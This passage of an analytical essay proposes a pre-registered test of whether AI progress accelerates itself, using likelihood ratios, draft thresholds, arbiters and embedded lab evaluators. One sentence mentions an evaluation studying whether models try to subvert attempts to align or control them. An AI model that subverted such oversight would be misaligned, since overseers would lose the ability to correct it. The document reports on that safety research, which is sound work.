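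METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects resolves most of the disagreement, but this is true only if the answer is yes. Treating each median as one person's forecast, a yes has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and 1.03 for the experts, so nearly all the convergence comes from the superforecasters. If, for illustration, both groups gave a yes a 30 percent chance, a no would lower the superforecasters' forecast to 3.7 percent and leave the experts' at 19.8 percent, widening the gap from 12 points to 16.

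Another drawback of the definition as a test of self-acceleration is that a big enough surge in chip purchases would satisfy it, though both groups thought that unlikely. Some participants also seem to have understood the terms differently from the researchers, despite the careful wording, and with 18 people, a few different answers could shift the medians. Still, the survey asked people who disagree how much one specific result would change their views, which is the information a test needs.

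### Opponents who could not find a near-term disagreement

Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by both teams in Asterisk, later set out what they agreed on.

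They all thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also agreed that automating part of AI research will speed up progress, but not dramatically, because the remaining parts will hold it back. Seeing either happen would therefore do little to show whose view is right. The statement does not define "dramatically", so it is unclear whether the doubling METR later estimated at Anthropic would qualify.

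Both sides accepted one decisive observation. The normal-technology view will have failed if, within the next decade, someone builds and deploys an AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, faster and more cheaply. This observation would come too late to be much use as a test of self-acceleration, and it would not show whether AI labour or compute had produced the result.

The authors said they were working together on metrics that would distinguish sooner between the two futures they describe. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper on measurement, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026). None of its 18 authors wrote *AI 2027*, so it is probably not the joint work they mentioned.

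### A draft test

The test below is an illustration with invented thresholds, dates and probabilities. Both camps would need to negotiate every line of a real version. "Output" means the gain in software efficiency from a team's methods, measured in doublings.

| Observation | Exact definition | Data holder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation stall | Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is below 50 percent for December 2027, using the method and rating model of August 2026 | Anthropic | 31 December 2027 |
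| Scarce-compute trial | Teams with a tenth of the usual experiment compute produce at least 40 percent more when extra AI agents double their labour | The laboratory that runs the trial | 30 June 2028 |
| Model comparison | With experiment compute fixed, teams using the newest model produce at least twice as much as teams using one five points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index | The laboratory that runs the trial | 31 December 2028 |
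| Agent plateau | On one research problem with fixed experiment compute, 10,000 agents achieve less than 10 percent more than 1,000 agents | An outside evaluator | 31 December 2028 |
| Compute shortage | Research compute at every participating laboratory grows by less than 10 percent a year for two years, and software efficiency grows at least as fast in the second year as in the year before the shortage | All participating laboratories | 31 December 2030; void without a shortage |

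The thresholds come from the earlier calculations. In the scarce-compute trial, for example, the 40 percent threshold lies between the 26 percent gain expected in the Cobb-Douglas case and the 57 percent gain expected if labour can easily replace compute.

Each camp then records the probability it gives each observation if the self-acceleration account is true and if the input-driven account is true. The next table lists these two probabilities in that order, followed by their ratio. The last two columns show the probability each camp commits to giving the self-acceleration account if the observation occurs and if it does not, starting from 80 percent for supporters and 10 percent for sceptics.

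| Observation | Supporters' probabilities and ratio | Sceptics' probabilities and ratio | Supporters move from 80% to | Sceptics move from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation stall | 10%, 25%: 0.4 | 15%, 30%: 0.5 | 62% if yes, 83% if no | 5% if yes, 12% if no |
| Scarce-compute trial | 70%, 15%: 4.7 | 60%, 20%: 3 | 95% if yes, 59% if no | 25% if yes, 5% if no |
| Model comparison | 50%, 10%: 5 | 40%, 10%: 4 | 95% if yes, 69% if no | 31% if yes, 7% if no |
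| Agent plateau | 40%, 70%: 0.6 | 30%, 75%: 0.4 | 70% if yes, 89% if no | 4% if yes, 24% if no |
| Compute shortage | 60%, 5%: 12 | 50%, 10%: 5 | 98% if yes, 63% if no | 36% if yes, 6% if no |

A stall in automation, a plateau in what agents achieve, or a "no" in any of the other three rows would count against self-acceleration. The camps' ratios differ because they explain the same result differently. Sceptics give the compute shortage a lower ratio than supporters do because they think leftover ideas could keep progress going. Supporters treat a plateau as weaker evidence than sceptics do because agents may run out of improvements to find on a single research problem.

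No single observation in the table would settle the dispute. The two camps start 70 points apart. The strongest result for self-acceleration would be software progress holding up through a compute shortage, and that would still leave them 62 points apart. The gap would narrow most, to about 53 points, if progress did not hold up.

The ratios for the five results can be multiplied together only if the results are independent under each account. If they are, and every result favoured self-acceleration, the sceptics' combined ratio would be about 204, which would raise their probability of self-acceleration from 10 percent to 96. If every result went the other way, the supporters' combined ratio would lower theirs from 80 percent to 7.

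### Combining results that share a cause

Any two good tests of self-acceleration will tend to agree, since both depend on which account is true. We can still multiply their likelihood ratios, unless the results would tend to agree even once we knew which account was true.

The scarce-compute trial and the model comparison could easily be linked in this way. Suppose one laboratory runs both, and its standard training recipe suits the kinds of methods AI agents find. Extra agents will then look too productive in the trial, as will the newest model in the comparison.

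The correct rule for two results is

combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given the first

On the sceptics' figures, the trial has a ratio of 3 and the comparison a ratio of 4, which multiply to 12. But the sceptics might think that, after a success in the trial, a success in the comparison is 60 percent likely if AI progress is accelerating itself and 40 percent likely if it isn't. The second ratio would then be only 1.5 and the combined ratio 4.5, so two successes would raise the sceptics' probability that AI progress is accelerating itself to 33 percent instead of 57.

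| Which experiments succeed | Probability if self-acceleration is true | Probability if input-driven is true | Correct ratio | Ratio from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 8% | 4.5 | 12 |
| Only the scarce-compute trial | 24% | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| Only the model comparison | 4% | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 36% | 78% | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Multiplying exaggerates the evidence when the results agree, whichever way they point. (That it happens to give the right answer when they disagree is a feature of these numbers.)

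Five yes-or-no results have 32 possible combinations, too many for most people to forecast sensibly. The camps could instead group closely related observations and forecast each combination within a group. Here the trial and the comparison would form one group, and the other three observations might be independent enough for the camps to multiply their forecasts. More simply, participants could restate their ratio for the next observation after each result, before anyone has seen the next one. This takes account of what they have learned, but it also lets someone who dislikes the early results make the later ones count for less, so the arbiter should require a reason for any large change.

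### Wording

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much the wording matters, because the estimated acceleration varied widely with the method of analysis. Part of the difference comes from which models count. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got a lower figure from all developers' models, which METR said might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

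An agreed definition has to specify the models, the version of the index, the baseline period and the statistical method. The camps could test their wording by separately applying it to the same few invented datasets. If they get different answers, the wording is ambiguous, and they can fix it before they use it on real data.

Sharp thresholds cause problems even when they are well worded. A gain of 39 percent in the scarce-compute trial is almost the same evidence as a gain of 41 percent, but under the draft the first is a failure and the second is a success. People can also disagree about whether the same data meets a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not reached its early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version of that report, found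 it plausible that they already had.

A better version would divide the possible results into bands, such as gains below 10 percent, from 10 to 40 percent and above 40 percent, and record each camp's probability for each band. Results near the middle would then have a ratio near 1 and change people's views very little. With a statistical model of the errors, the camps could calculate a ratio for the exact figure instead of using bands.

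### The arbiter

The arbiter needs access to confidential data, the skill to analyse it and no stake in the answer. METR has the access and the skill. It took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. But some of its staff have publicly said how close they think dramatic acceleration is, so sceptics might want to choose a second arbiter themselves.

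Even a careful arbiter's views can shift during the work. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of what might limit Anthropic's progress changed several times in eleven weeks, and that METR was not confident in its conclusion that nothing significant would limit it in the next 12 months. If the camps record beforehand how they will interpret the results, the outcome depends less on the arbiter's latest opinion.

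The Forecasting Research Institute has already tried something similar with a trial of whether language models help people with laboratory biology. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how researchers asked forecasters to predict the trial's results and what those results would mean for the risk from biological weapons and accidents, then surveyed them again after the results were in. The models helped much less than most forecasters expected, and most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

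Forecasting only the result would have been less useful. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to TheZvi, and the estimate for Anthropic surprised METR's team. Their surprise doesn't show how far they should change their minds about whether the acceleration will sustain itself.

People in neither camp could also record forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a regular expert panel, and its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round of questions about AI speeding up its own development. If the outsiders' ratios were much closer to one camp's than the other's, the arbiter could ask the other camp to explain the difference.

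### Spoiled measurements

Some measurements will fail, for example because a trial loses half its teams, a benchmark leaks into training data, or a laboratory moves chips between groups during an experiment. The simplest rule is to give a spoiled measurement a likelihood ratio of 1, so that nobody changes their estimate. The camps should agree beforehand on a rule for what counts as spoiled, such as a maximum standard error or a maximum share of missing teams. The arbiter should then apply that rule without seeing which camp the result favors.

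A ratio of 1 is wrong if the reason a result is missing depends on the result. Suppose a laboratory always publishes successes in the scarce-compute trial but sometimes withholds failures. Silence then means that the trial failed, so for sceptics it has a ratio of 0.5, the same as a published failure. If the laboratory withholds only successes, perhaps because they would help competitors, silence has a ratio of 3 in favour of self-acceleration. Outsiders who don't know the laboratory's motive can't tell which ratio applies. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to commit, before the experiment starts, to publishing the result.

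### Laboratories hold the data

The most practical objection is that four of the five observations depend on data that only laboratories have and that they have little reason to share. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* notes that existing transparency laws largely don't require them to share it.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies as embedded evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access like an employee's and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Someone with that access could check how much compute a team had used, whether extra agents had their own chips and whether the company had left any teams out of the results.

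It is less clear what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

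A test with fixed definitions would need fewer disclosures than METR's assessment did. For each row, the evaluator could publish a yes, a no or the band the result fell in, and confirm that everyone followed the plan. None of that would tell competitors which methods had worked, so Anthropic's main reason for its redactions would be weaker. The contract would have to guarantee publication whatever the result.

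The first arrangements are too narrow for this purpose. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes TheZvi, welcomes them but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One assessor, the safety organisation Apollo Research, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. This work is important, but it does not measure acceleration, and it is much shorter than the four-year draft test. The agreement does let Apollo Research explain publicly what limited its work, a right that any arbiter would need.

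Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. By that standard, Faculty could check data for the test but shouldn't decide its result.

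The compute-shortage row needs comparable data from several laboratories. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at more than one laboratory at a time. Under such a rule, separate evaluators could still follow the same written plan and send only growth rates to the arbiter.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes another approach, based on 14 metrics, and considers how practical and how sensitive each one is. Companies could fairly easily report how many researchers they have, how they divide their compute and what share of research spending goes to compute. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry-wide totals. Those totals would be enough to show that a shortage had begun, but not to compare teams within a company.

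### Published targets change behaviour

Once a threshold is public, a laboratory can aim for one side of it. A company preparing to sell shares may want its progress to look fast, while one whose safety policy imposes new duties when progress doubles may want it to look slow. Either company could easily push the automation index in the direction it prefers. For example, a company could raise the index without changing how it does research by splitting projects into pieces small enough for AI to lead.

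Chan, Padarath and colleagues also warn that benchmark questions can leak into training data and that companies may publish strong results while leaving out weak ones. The arbiter could reduce these risks by keeping the final evaluation tasks secret, or by choosing them at random from a large pool after the teams have finished. The camps could also give the arbiter their exact thresholds in a sealed record and publish them with the results.

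Trials that compare teams inside one laboratory are harder to manipulate than company-wide figures, because a general effort to look fast raises both groups' results. They can still be manipulated, because staff know which teams have the extra agents and managers could give those teams projects that suit AI. The trials therefore have to randomize projects as well as teams.

### What a null result rules out

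If every result goes against self-acceleration, supporters could answer that the AI of 2028 was not good enough and that the next generation will be. A commenter on the January 2026 post argues that if AI that can replace human researchers does not set off an acceleration, that shows only that this level of capability is insufficient, and a later advance could still do it.

The objection is correct, and it can be put into numbers. Suppose the supporters' 80 percent has three parts: 20 percent that the loop sustains itself once AI can handle week-long research projects, 30 percent that it takes month-long projects, and 30 percent that it takes something beyond that. A perfect test at the week-long level finds no self-sustaining acceleration. The supporters drop the first 20 points, which leaves 60 of the remaining 80, or 75 percent. After a second perfect null result at the month-long level,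 they are at 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. (All of these numbers are illustrations.)

Supporters who expected the loop to start earlier would have to lower their probability much more. If they had put 75 of their 80 percentage points on the first two levels, the same two results would reduce it to 20 percent. A null result is strong evidence only against people who have said at what level they expect the acceleration to begin.

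The post's author replies that early AI researchers will probably work much like a large human workforce, particularly while people still manage them. Low returns at that stage would make the start of a takeoff less likely, even if they are weak evidence about its later stages. The commenter thinks a takeoff depends on some cognitive ability that AI will eventually scale up but people can't, in which case the early returns would be uninformative. Supporters should therefore record different ratios for the same null result, depending on which view they hold.

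The test should therefore record AI's capability level along with each result. A suitable marker, from METR's pilot survey, is whether AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Supporters would state how much of their probability depends on each level, and name a level beyond which they would give up the claim. That level can't be too remote. The commenter points out that by the time AI reaches it, companies may have bought so much more compute that nobody could attribute an acceleration to software alone.
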